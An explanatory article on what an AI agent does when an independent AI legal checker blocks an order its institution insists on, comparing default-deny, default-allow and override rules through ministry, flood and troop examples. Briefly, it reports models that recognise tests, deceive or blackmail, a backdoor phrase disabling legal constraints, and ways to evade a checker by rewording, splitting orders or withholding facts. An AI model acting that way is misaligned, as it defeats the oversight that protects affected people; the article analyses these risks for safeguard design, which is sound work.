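# Deadlock rules for an AI agent whose legal checker blocks an order

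## The order, the legal checker and the deadlock

A deadlock rule determines what an AI agent does when a legal reviewer has blocked an order and the body that gave the order still insists on it. The question arises from proposals to let AI systems do the work of ministries, armies and companies while a separate system reviews the legality of the orders they receive. Suppose a ministry tells its agent to stop a payment, and the reviewer finds that the statute forbids this. The ministry's lawyers read the statute differently and repeat the order. The agent has to follow one of the two readings, at least temporarily, and the system's designers have to decide beforehand which one.

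The *institution* is the public body or company whose orders the agent carries out, not any one person in it. A general, for example, can give an order that the army never authorised. The *agent* is the AI system that would carry out the order. The *checker* is a separate reviewer, usually another AI system, that judges whether the order is legal.

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, in the law-review article *Law-Following AI* (2025), define an "AI agent" as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as an expert, though they concede that a statute would need a looser definition. Blycha, Myint and colleagues, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), use the term for any system, in software or hardware, that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Their definition includes drones and autonomous weapons. It suits this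 subject better, since some of the hardest orders are to open floodgates or move armoured vehicles. The absence of human approval is the most important part of the definition, because a clerk who has to approve each action can also refuse to.

### Officials who can refuse

Governments have always relied on people to carry out their orders, and the law permits or requires some of those people to refuse unlawful ones. Under American agency law, as *Law-Following AI* summarises it, an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions and cannot escape personal liability by saying they were following an order. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the President. Civil servants also have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear. People follow these rules out of conscience and because they fear prison, lawsuits and disgrace.

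Human refusal sometimes works as a check on a large scale. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post by the research group Forethought, notes that various South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and says they probably prevented something worse. It also mentions a quieter form of resistance, in which officials carry out a clearly unlawful order as slowly as they can.

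An AI agent cannot be sent to prison or lose a career. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call an agent an "AI henchman" if it is loyal to its principal (the person or body it acts for) and has no built-in constraint to follow the law. Like a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit, it obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal. But the law often cannot hurt a government much. Immunity doctrines shield the state and its officials from many lawsuits, public employers often pay the damages that officials owe, and a president can pardon crimes. An AI henchman therefore has the least reason to obey the law when it works for a government, whose orders are the most dangerous.

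*Law-Following AI* describes a prisoner who needs a dose of medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden, wanting to make an example of him, forges a physician's note with instructions for the pharmacist to withhold it, and the damage happens before his lawyer can reach a court. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue her for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, he has no remedy for the same injury. He cannot sue the agent, because the statute applies only to persons. He cannot sue the medical staff, because the agent deceived them, and the state is immune.

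The example depends on a particular American combination of immunities, and a legislature could change that by creating a new right to sue. Even then, the man would be compensated only after he had lost his sight.

Human officials often carry out unlawful orders. For example, they set up and ran Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automation to raise debts against welfare recipients. Blycha and colleagues cite it as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. But the argument for worrying about obedient agents only requires that refusal works some of the time, because replacing everyone who might refuse with such agents would remove that check.

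### Loyal within the law

O'Keefe and co-authors propose "law-following AI", agents that are loyal to their principals but only within the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to a lawful end. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, distinguish the technology from the policy of requiring it in certain settings, and use the same name for the research field that has grown up around both. As one such policy, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law.

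The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI system is not a person, so at present there is no law for it to break. *Law-Following AI* proposes a category of "legal actor", an entity that bears duties but need not have any rights. The article gives the example of a knife that could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its own blade. It would be reasonable to require that knife to do so, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing.

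The checker uses law rather than ethics partly because elected legislatures made the law, while an AI company's ethical code comes from the company. The law also has a short list of authoritative sources, and courts to settle disputes about what those sources mean. In a deadlock, however, the courts may be too slow to help, because a ruling may take months and the agent has to do something today.

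The proposal is more modest than its name suggests. It covers core constitutional, criminal and tort law first, lets an agent take some legal risk, and leaves open how an agent should decide when the law is uncertain. Whether it can work depends on two further things.

One question is whether AI systems can reason about law well enough. The trend favours the proposal. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades. But unlike an exam, a ministry's order may not supply the relevant facts.

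The other is whether training can make the disposition last, and the doubts about this are more serious. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance". In experiments, some models have recognised a test and adjusted their behaviour to pass it, and others have deceived and blackmailed despite explicit prohibitions. An agent might therefore appear lawful throughout its evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens. Hernandez Delgado accepts the legal half of the proposal but asks for monitoring after deployment, which already suggests the need for a second system.

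### Taking the legal judgment out of the agent

O'Keefe's earlier forum sketch, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes an AI system whose evaluation of an action's legality sometimes overrides its evaluation of the action's benefit to the human it serves. The same model makes both evaluations, so it checks the legality of its own plans.

There are several reasons to keep the legal checker separate from the agent. Developers train the agent to finish tasks, and that training may bias its legal judgment towards letting the task go ahead. Whoever can retrain or re-instruct the agent can also change its view of the law, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches the legal constraints off. Outsiders can also test a separate checker on its own and compare its recorded answers with later court decisions. A separate checker is probably cheaper to keep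 up to date, too. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, observe that changing a model's initial training may cost far more than changing the filters around it.

Human lawyers could do the checking, but *Law-Following AI* points out that consulting them on every legal question would make agents far less efficient. It mentions specialist "AI lawyers" that might give legal advice as fast as the agents work. Giving such a system the power to stop an order would go beyond that advisory role.

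*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes a legal checker that is not separate enough from the firm it checks. A compliance and legal agent screens the actions that the insurer's other agents propose. It passes an action if the legal, environmental, social and governance rules permit it, and otherwise blocks it. This is a sensible internal control, but the filter belongs to the insurer, and managers who dislike a result may be able to have their engineers change which actions it permits. A deadlock can hardly arise in such a firm, because the firm can change the checker whenever it blocks an order.

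A checker that can disagree with the institution giving the orders needs a different operator, whose budget and career do not depend on that institution. Blycha and colleagues make the related point that rules the deploying organisation writes alone can limit what an agent reaches, but do not settle the authority under which it acts.

The checker also needs a different model from the agent's. RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?*, a trade press article, argues that models trained on largely the same internet make correlated mistakes, and compares the remedy to aircraft, whose primary and backup hydraulics must share no common failure. The argument rests on analogy, but some made-up numbers show why it matters. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss one unlawful order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one unlawful order in a hundred gets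 past both. If they always make the same mistakes, one in ten still does, and the checker adds confidence without catching anything the agent missed. With two models from different developers, the rate will fall somewhere in between.

Finally, the institution must have no power to edit the checker's model, its instructions or the legal texts it consults. The facts given to the checker are harder to protect, because the institution usually supplies them. For example, a ministry may get approval without editing the checker if it describes 40,000 disputed payments as "duplicates".

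This is mostly a design proposal. No ministry or army appears to run a checker with these properties yet. Kolt and colleagues list, as one of many options for developers, filters that could test whether an instruction or a proposed action breaks the law. Existing filters such as Meta's Llama Guard, whose hazard categories include violent crime and defamation, sort content and do not review official orders. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a research system that scores texts against thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments, explains its scores and escalates cases, but the system only assesses documents. The architecture of Blycha and colleagues comes closest. Its software evaluates machine-readable legal instruments at the moment of each act, and it includes a component called a "legal interlock" (in engineering, an interlock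 keeps a machine from running until some condition holds). It is also a proposal, from November 2026, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

### Pass, block or no answer

The checker can give three answers. *Pass* means that it finds no sufficient legal objection, not that the order is wise or kind. *Block* means that the order is illegal or too likely to be. Somebody has to decide how likely is too likely by choosing a threshold *t*, and the checker blocks the order whenever it puts the chance of illegality, *p*, above *t*. The checker will stop many lawful orders if *t* is 10 per cent and let through many unlawful ones if it is 90 per cent.

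*No answer* covers a checker that is offline, has run out of time, lacks the facts or cannot reach a conclusion. The insurers' filter has no such value, since it removes any action outside the permitted set and keeps the rest. The difference between *no answer* and a block matters because a checker that gives no answer has not found anything wrong. A designer may still want the agent to wait, but for a different reason than after a block.

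The agent will often make its own legal assessment, particularly if its developers followed O'Keefe's advice, so the agent, the legal checker and whoever gave the order can all disagree.

| Institution | Agent's own assessment | Checker's answer | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the order | Lawful | Pass | Agreement; the agent carries out the order |
| Insists | Lawful | Block | Deadlock |
| Insists | Unlawful | Block | Deadlock, with agent and checker in agreement |
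| Withdraws | Either | Block | The order lapses |
| Insists | Unlawful | Pass | Reverse case; only the agent objects |
| Insists | Either | No answer | Nobody has completed the review |

A *deadlock* occurs when the checker has blocked an order and the institution still insists on it. The agent's own assessment does not affect whether there is a deadlock, and it should not decide the outcome. If it did, an institution could win every time by tuning its agent to agree.

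The reverse problem arises when the checker passes an order that looks criminal to the agent. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a similar case with a human legal office in the checker's place. A general orders autonomous forces into Washington and presents a genuine memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the American executive branch treats as binding. The AI system finds the memorandum's reasoning unsound, but does not know that the office's new head is an associate of the general. It may be helping a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate authority. An agent that must carry out whatever the checker passes will carry out every order passed by mistake. Allowing the agent to refuse on any legal doubt gives it a second veto and makes the checker's approval count for little. Letting it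 refuse flagrant crimes, and report lesser doubts while proceeding, seems the least bad arrangement.

### Three rules and three orders

The main case is an order that the checker blocks and the institution insists on. The checker has done what it was designed to do, but the institution, which may well have good lawyers and an elected minister, says the checker is wrong. *Law-Following AI* includes a similar problem in its list of open questions. The President can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and the article does not settle whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes refuse to follow them.

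Three rules are available. Under *default-deny*, nobody carries out a blocked order unless the block is lifted. Under *default-allow*, the institution may *override* the block, which means formally deciding to proceed despite it, with or without conditions. Under *escalation*, human reviewers outside the dispute make a binding decision.

Which of these is tolerable depends a good deal on the order, and three invented ones will serve as tests.

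In the *benefits order*, a ministry tells its agent to suspend payments to 40,000 households based on a disputed reading of a statute. The checker interprets the statute the opposite way. There is time to argue, but a household that loses its home after missing a month's rent may not get it back, even if the ministry turns out to be wrong.

In the *flood order*, an agency tells its agent to open a gate within two hours, flooding private farmland to spare a town. The checker doubts that the agency has the power to do this. Waiting is also a decision, because it leaves the town to flood.

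The *troop order* is a simpler case similar to Davidson's scenario. A general tells an AI agent to send units of autonomous vehicles to the capital, alleging that foreign agents have infiltrated the government. The allegation might be true, and the legal checker can't quickly verify it. But if the general is lying, there are no soldiers further down the chain of command to refuse the order.

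## Default-deny: a blocked order stays blocked

Suppose the ministry in the benefits case works under default-deny. The checker has blocked the order to suspend payments, so the 40,000 households keep receiving their money. Even if the minister repeats the order, signs it personally and attaches a memorandum from the ministry's lawyers, the agent will not suspend payments until someone lifts the block.

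Under default-deny, the designers have to specify who can lift a block and on what grounds. The institution can't lift it just by insisting, because that would make the rule default-allow. The checker can lift it if new information, such as a fact the institution left out or a judgment from last week, brings *p*, its estimate of the chance of illegality, down to the threshold *t*. A court can lift it by ruling that the order is lawful, and a legislature can by changing the statute. If none of them acts, the block stays indefinitely. Nobody has to review it, which is the main difference from escalation.

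The checker should reconsider a blocked order only when it gets new material. Suppose it passes an unlawful order by mistake one time in ten, and its mistakes depend on small differences in wording. A ministry that rewords the same order and submits it ten times then has a 65 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The block also has to cover the act being ordered, or the ministry could get around it by splitting the order into forty smaller ones, each suspending a thousand households.

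Default-deny can be narrow or strict. Under the narrow version, only a block stops an order, so the order goes ahead if the checker gives no answer. The strict version requires the checker to pass an order before it goes ahead.

### Access by permission

The strict version is an old principle of computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for designing mechanisms that control who may use stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so the system refuses every request unless it finds a reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

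Their argument is about what happens when designers make mistakes. If someone leaves a name off a list of permitted users, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and an administrator corrects the list. If someone leaves a name off a list of forbidden users, an intruder gets in and nothing looks wrong. Any large system will have cases that nobody thought about properly, so it is safer if those cases end in refusal.

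Much of this also applies to a legal checker. If the checker stops a lawful order, the ministry will complain loudly and has lawyers to help, but the victims of an unlawful order may never find out about it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of AI agents at the American tax agency that pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of a conscious decision, so the victims have no basis for a constitutional claim.

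The assumption that refusal is safe carries over less well. A file usually stays the same if nobody opens it, but a river keeps rising while the gate is shut. Refusal can do harm even in computing, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* counts unauthorised denial of use as a security violation. A file also often has an owner who can grant access on request, while nobody in a ministry owns the statute. Saltzer and Schroeder thought a violation of their principles was a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look at the design again, but they did not regard the principles as absolute rules.

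### Combining the ministry's answer with the checker's

XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a language for writing access rules, published by the standards body OASIS. In its 2024 draft of version 4.0, OASIS explains that vendors ship general-purpose products with the widest possible privileges so that they work everywhere, and most customers then have to restrict those privileges. A general-purpose AI agent would probably reach a ministry with similarly wide privileges.

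XACML separates the component that makes a decision from the component that enforces it, much as the checker is separate from the agent. Several policies may apply to the same request, perhaps one from the legal department and one from finance, and they may disagree. Each gives one of four answers: permit, deny, not applicable, or indeterminate, which means that the evaluation failed, for example because a fact was missing. A "combining algorithm" then turns the separate answers into one. Four of the algorithms in version 3.0 matter here:

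- *Deny-overrides*: one deny settles the matter, whatever the other answers are.
- *Permit-overrides*: one permit settles it.
- *Deny-unless-permit*: the result is permit if any answer is permit, and otherwise deny.
- *Permit-unless-deny*: the result is deny if any answer is deny, and otherwise permit.

Suppose a designer runs the benefits order through each of them, entering the ministry's instruction and the checker's finding as answers. The ministry's answer is always "permit" because it wants the payments suspended.

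| Algorithm | Checker permits | Checker denies | Checker indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Permit | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit cannot keep a blocked order blocked, although it sounds like the strictest of the four algorithms. The ministry's own permit satisfies it, so the checker's deny has no effect. The standard describes it as an algorithm for cases where a permit should have priority over a deny. Permit-unless-deny enforces every block, but it also permits an order when the check fails. A ministry could therefore get its way by taking the checker offline or withholding a fact that the checker needs.

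Deny-overrides handles failure more precisely because it tracks which decisions the failed policy could have returned. If that policy could only have permitted the request, another policy can still permit it. If it could have denied the request, as a legal checker could, the result stays indeterminate. The agent's software then needs another rule for handling that result.

The results change if the ministry has no vote. The checker's answer is then the only input, and all four algorithms return a permit or deny unchanged. They differ only when the checker fails. In that case, deny-unless-permit refuses the order, permit-unless-deny allows it, and the other two return indeterminate. The strict version of default-deny is therefore deny-unless-permit with the checker as the only voter. A designer who gives the institution a vote on its own order switches to default-allow, perhaps without noticing.

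XACML also has a useful procedure for missing facts. The deciding component can list a missing fact, and the requester can resubmit the request with that fact. The component may not list a fact the requester has already supplied, so the exchange eventually ends in an answer. A legal checker could treat *no answer* the same way, although the ministry would be supplying the evidence in its own case.

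### Filters and refusals in current designs

*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* applies default-deny to a whole firm. In symbols, its compliance filter treats a proposed action *a* as follows:

$$a^{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in D \cap E \cap G \\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *D*, *E* and *G* are the sets of actions that meet the legal rules, the environmental rules, and the social and governance rules. If the underwriting agent proposes a policy outside *D*, the output is empty and the firm makes no offer. Another agent, the orchestrator, checks that the remaining actions are consistent with each other and can veto or delay more of them. The design has no procedure for restoring an action the filter has removed.

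The same paper also models the law as a penalty, subtracted from the firm's utility when the firm breaks a legal rule. If that penalty is finite, a sufficiently profitable violation is still worth committing, whereas the filter blocks illegal orders regardless of profit. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that public servants should likewise refuse illegal orders, rather than carry them out and accept the sanction. They point out that the preferred remedy for a constitutional violation is an injunction, which stops the conduct, rather than damages.

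AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, whether or not a separate checker exists. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan noted in 2025 that leading developers had begun to instruct their systems to obey the law even when someone tells them to break it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, Claude can refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic.

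In a passage reproduced in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it refuses. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should make clear that it is not helping, and should not secretly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. That rules out the official's tactic of carrying out a bad order very slowly. Claude need not give its reasons, but a legal checker would have to, because a ministry can't respond to an objection without knowing what it is.

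These rules may not apply to the agent that a ministry or an army uses. *Claude's Constitution* covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Under the order of authority described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

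A ministry that built its agent on an OpenAI model would be a developer in this scheme, and its officials would be users. Neither could lift one of OpenAI's boundaries. Under this form of default-deny, only a private company can lift the block, an odd arrangement for a dispute about public law. The firm boundaries also concern safety, so they would probably stop the troop order more readily than the benefits order, where the question is how to read a statute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A deadlock between two plausible readings of a statute is a difficult case of this kind.

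### The argument for letting a block stand

The argument for default-deny has three premises. Unlawful acts by the state are hard to remedy. Refusing an order is usually reversible, because the institution can give the order again. The agent has no personal liability, so fear of punishment will not stop it from obeying an unlawful order. If all three are true, the agent should wait whenever there is serious legal doubt.

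The premise about remedies is well supported for the United States, given its immunity doctrines. It is weaker in a country whose courts can annul an order within days and whose treasury pays full compensation. Its strength also depends on the type of harm, since a ministry can repay missed benefits with interest but can't undo an eviction.

Software can log every step it takes, which might make some remedies easier. But O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, worries that AI systems could meticulously cover their tracks and frustrate attempts to hold anyone accountable. The outcome depends on who controls the logs. A record of every block and every pass, kept by a separate operator, would help a court later under any deadlock rule.

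The claim that refusal is reversible is the weakest of the three. It holds for many administrative orders. If the checker wrongly stops a ministry from closing an office, the ministry can close it next month. In the benefits case, however, the ministry overpays 40,000 households for as long as a wrongful block is in dispute. It may then try to recover money that people have already spent, and Robodebt showed how badly such efforts can go. In the flood case, the refusal cannot be reversed after two hours, which raises the separate question of whether stopping is safe in an emergency.

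The troop order supports the premise better. If the general is lying, refusal may prevent a coup. Once autonomous units have occupied the capital for a usurper, there may be nobody left who can order them to withdraw. If he is telling the truth, the delay could do harm, but the government still has human soldiers and police, and a civilian leader can confirm the order.

Few would dispute that AI agents lack personal liability. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan cite the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates a very powerful check on executive officials. They also discuss Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders a special-forces team to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune, but obedient AI agents would face no threat of punishment for carrying out the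 order.

This argument shows that something has to replace the subordinate's fear of prison. It doesn't show that the replacement must be a block that nobody can lift, because the law could instead punish the human who insists on the order. Human subordinates also don't refuse every order that might be illegal, so a checker that blocks at a 10 per cent chance of illegality, with no override, would be much stricter than the human check it replaces. The argument supports default-deny most clearly where the checker is confident that the order is illegal and the harm would be permanent.

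It also assumes that the checker is usually right when it blocks. If most blocks were mistakes, the difficulty of remedying unlawful acts would be a poor reason to obey the checker.

### When the order is to stop

In the cases so far, a block has kept the agent from acting, but often the agent is already acting and the order is to stop.

Suppose a ministry's agent has for years compared medical records with tax records to look for benefit fraud. A new minister takes legal advice, concludes that the programme is illegal and orders the agent to end it. The checker blocks her order because a statute requires sixty days' public notice before any anti-fraud programme ends, so the agent keeps searching medical records. The checker may be right about the notice, but its block lets the more serious violation continue.

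Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "complete mediation", deals with part of this. It requires a system to check every access to every object, and to be cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. Such a checker would examine each new search of the medical records. If it found the searches illegal, as the minister did, it would block them too, and the programme would end without her order. Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss an owner who withdraws someone's access to a file while they are using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may cause severe disruption, and the same is true of stopping a public programme.

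Checking each new act doesn't prevent unlawful conduct that continues without one. Suppose an agency is holding a man in a cell without legal grounds. The director orders the agent to unlock the door, and the checker blocks the order because only a judge can sign a release. If the agent then does nothing, the man stays in the cell. The checker needs to assess both releasing him and continuing to hold him. If it finds both unlawful, the block on his release isn't enough to justify keeping him there.

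An exemption for all orders that merely stop something would be too broad, because it would also cover the benefits order. The ministry reads the statute as forbidding the payments, so it sees the order as ending an unlawful programme, but the households would lose their rent money.

The underlying problem is that new orders have to get past the checker while existing arrangements mostly don't, so the rule favours whoever set up those arrangements. This can be unfair between governments that respect the law equally. Suppose the checker wrongly blocks one lawful order in twenty. A government elected to make large changes might need 200 new orders and lose about ten lawful ones, while a government content with things as they are might need only twenty and lose about one.

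A fairer version of default-deny would send running programmes to the checker at fixed intervals and judge them by the same threshold as new orders. Some bias toward running programmes would remain, because halting a programme that people already depend on causes harm that blocking a plan does not.

### A default ban on whole deployments

O'Keefe's May 2026 proposal applies the same rule to whole AI systems instead of single orders. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", areas of government where the executive branch could not use certain types of AI without specific statutory approval. His suggestions include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Many agencies would fall entirely outside the list.

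To lift the ban for one system, the president would send Congress a detailed description of the system, including its safeguards, permitted users and uses, and the modifications the executive could make later. Congress could negotiate changes and would then vote on an exception through ordinary legislation. The ban would still apply to every other system. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would approve some things in advance, including testing and development, and perhaps narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many civil servants.

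The proposal is modelled loosely on the Senate's power to confirm officials, which focuses on senior posts because the Senate can't vet every employee. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who leads the department.

It would also catch abuses that a checker of individual orders would miss. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use the system against its opponents and ignore its allies' crimes. Each warrant might be valid and each defendant guilty, so a checker looking at one order at a time could pass them all. The victims would struggle in court, because selective prosecution is very hard to prove. O'Keefe accepts that legal constraints alone can't prevent an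 AI system from exploiting loopholes, since using a loophole is legal by definition.

The obvious objection to a default ban is gridlock. Congress is unpopular, polarised and slow, and under a ban its failure to act has the same effect as a refusal. Useful systems could wait for years while the government's capacity suffered. O'Keefe calls these concerns reasonable, but he finds it hard to see how AI could transform the executive branch without disaster unless Congress oversees it more aggressively. He adds that detailed control has precedents, since early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations. He also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staff, to give members technical advice they can trust, though he admits that such resources are unlikely to end Congress's "current slumber".

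The reply makes a good case for oversight but does less to show that gridlock would be tolerable. A stronger answer is that human investigators and prosecutors can keep doing the work while Congress delays. A default ban on a new deployment therefore usually does much less harm than a block on the flood order. That advantage will shrink if agencies stop hiring and training people because they expect approval, or if criminals and hostile states use AI to outpace human investigators. The opposite danger is that an approval outlives the reasons for it, which Congress could limit with the sunset clauses O'Keefe suggests for especially risky systems. When the approval expired, the ban would apply again, and the executive would have to persuade Congress to renew the approval.

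## Default-allow: the institution may override the checker

Under default-allow, the minister in the benefits case can suspend the payments even though the checker has blocked her order. She has to hear an independent legal objection first. If she still insists, the agent carries out the order, and the households have to seek a remedy in court.

In the weakest version of this rule, a block is only advice. The agent reports the checker's finding, the ministry repeats the order, and the agent carries it out. Repeating an order takes almost no effort, and the ministry's engineers could write software that resubmits every blocked order automatically, so that no human reads the objection. Many unlawful orders are probably honest mistakes, and advice can help a ministry that has overlooked a statute. But it does little to restrain a ministry that knows it is breaking the law.

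Under a stricter rule, the *conditional override*, the agent refuses until a named person with the right authority signs the order, gives reasons for rejecting the objection and notifies an outside body. The institution can still insist, but doing so has consequences for the person who signs.

A legislature can also limit the grounds for an override. Under a South African statute on Parliament's spending, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Executive directive with financial implications*, the executive authority may instruct the accounting officer to proceed with a directive only if the expenditure is exceptional and cannot wait without serious prejudice to Parliament, or if it is unforeseeable, unavoidable and approved by Parliament. The authority must put its instruction and reasons in writing. Under a similar rule for AI agents, an agency could override the checker in the flood case, where waiting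 is dangerous, but probably not in the benefits case.

Several governments have long used conditional overrides with human subordinates.

### The accounting officer's request

In British central government, the permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department, is also its *accounting officer*, the person Parliament calls to account for the department's money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), accounting officers must test significant proposals against four standards:

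- *Regularity*: the spending has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and the Treasury's consent, and it fits the budget.
- *Propriety*: it meets high standards of public conduct and Parliament's expectations.
- *Value for money*: it is a better use of public funds than the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- *Feasibility*: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

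When a proposal fails one of these tests, the accounting officer first tries to change it. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer requests a written direction and specifies which standard the proposal fails. Once the minister replies with an instruction to proceed, the officer must obey "without further ado" and send the papers to the Treasury, two parliamentary committees, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. The officer must also publish the request and the direction promptly, unless the public interest requires confidentiality. From then on, the minister answers for the decision.

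In *Letter from Cat Little CB* (Little, 2026), the Cabinet Office's accounting officer asked the Prime Minister for a direction on severance pay for the departing Cabinet Secretary, Sir Chris Wormald. She found the payment regular and feasible, but it was more than his contract entitled him to, and she could not conclude that it was value for money. She also had a conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Secretary helps manage permanent secretaries like her. She noted that the Prime Minister could consider things she could not, such as the public interest in settling the matter.

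Ministers often have respectable reasons to insist. In a case from the Institute for Government's *One direction* (2015), the transport secretary wanted bidders for two northern English rail franchises to invest in 120 new vehicles. His permanent secretary objected that this was more than necessary. The minister answered that uncomfortable, low-quality trains were incompatible with the government's plans for the northern economy. A politician can take passengers' comfort into account, although it did not count in the accounting officer's tests.

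Peter Riddell, quoted by Civil Service World, said the letters follow "a long period of vigorous argument". Some proposals change or disappear during that period, so the number of directions understates the rule's effect.

### How often ministers insist

Ministers in London rarely issued directions before the pandemic. According to Prospect's *No minister*, they had issued 89 since 1990, the vast majority after objections about value for money. The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade.

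The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted ministerial directions across the United Kingdom from April 1998 to October 2022. Ministers issued 105 in Northern Ireland, 82 in Westminster, five in Scotland and one in Wales. Of the 69 that Northern Irish ministers issued after January 2020, 51 were responses to COVID-19. Permanent secretaries cited value for money in 56 of those 69 cases and affordability in eight.

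These figures are weak evidence about a legal checker because they mostly record ministers overruling officials on whether spending was worthwhile. A minister who often approves poor-value spending might still hesitate to sign an order after a written warning that it was illegal.

They are also incomplete. Before 2011, a direction could stay secret for years. The government's online list, *Ministerial Directions*, describes a presumption of publication since 2011, with an exception for confidential matters. In *Ministerial Powers*, a parliamentary answer from the Treasury, Murray (2026) would not say whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024. But under the guidance in *Public spending* (2021), the Comptroller and Auditor General receives every direction and informs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

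In Northern Ireland, after the departmental minister signs a direction, the permanent secretary also needs consent from the finance minister or, for decisions that affect several departments, the whole Executive. Ministers there have still issued more directions than those in any other part of the UK. Directions can also stall when no one is in office to approve them. Three directions in 2022 remained unapproved because the caretaker finance minister left office while his department was waiting for further information.

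### Directions and unlawful spending

Regularity includes having a legal basis, but HM Treasury does not let a minister authorise illegal spending by signing a direction. A court can still find the action unlawful.

A direction can cover breaches of public finance rules. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* gives two examples. A department may need to spend more than Parliament has voted when a crisis begins late in the financial year, or it may need to start a new service before the relevant bill becomes law. A direction is available in both cases, although the spending remains irregular in the first and improper in the second. But if a statute requires the Treasury's consent, spending without that consent is unlawful. In that case, a department that cannot reach the Treasury in time should use a different legal power.

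An accounting officer must promptly follow a minister's direction, but a direction cannot make an unlawful act lawful. The Treasury therefore wants the legal question settled before the minister signs. HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments Guidance* (2023) requires at least "a respectable argument" that the action is lawful. The hardest cases can go to the Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers, whose view then determines the legal part of the assessment. The minister can therefore overrule her accounting officer on value for money, but she cannot overrule the Law Officers just by signing a direction. However, the Law Officers are members of the same government, so they are less independent than the checker should be.

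A September 2026 letter to all ministers, the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), gave them more discretion. In it, the Chancellor, the First Secretary of State and the Attorney General wrote that the government will always act within the law, but that ministers decide how to proceed whenever there is "a tenable legal argument", and that acting can be right even when the legal risk is high. They also promised to update the guidance for government lawyers that week.

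The letter does not define "tenable" as a probability. Suppose it means at least a one-in-five chance that the order is lawful, and suppose the checker blocks any order that is more than 50 per cent likely to be illegal. The minister could then override blocks on orders that are between 50 and 80 per cent likely to be illegal, but nobody could override a block above 80 per cent.

An AI system could apply such a rule if the checker ruled separately on whether to block the order and on whether anyone may override the block. The institution must not make the second ruling itself, because if the minister decides whether her own argument is tenable, the rule no longer limits her. Similarly, a contract permitting "all lawful purposes" restricts a buyer very little if the buyer decides what is lawful.

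### Chile's decree of insistence

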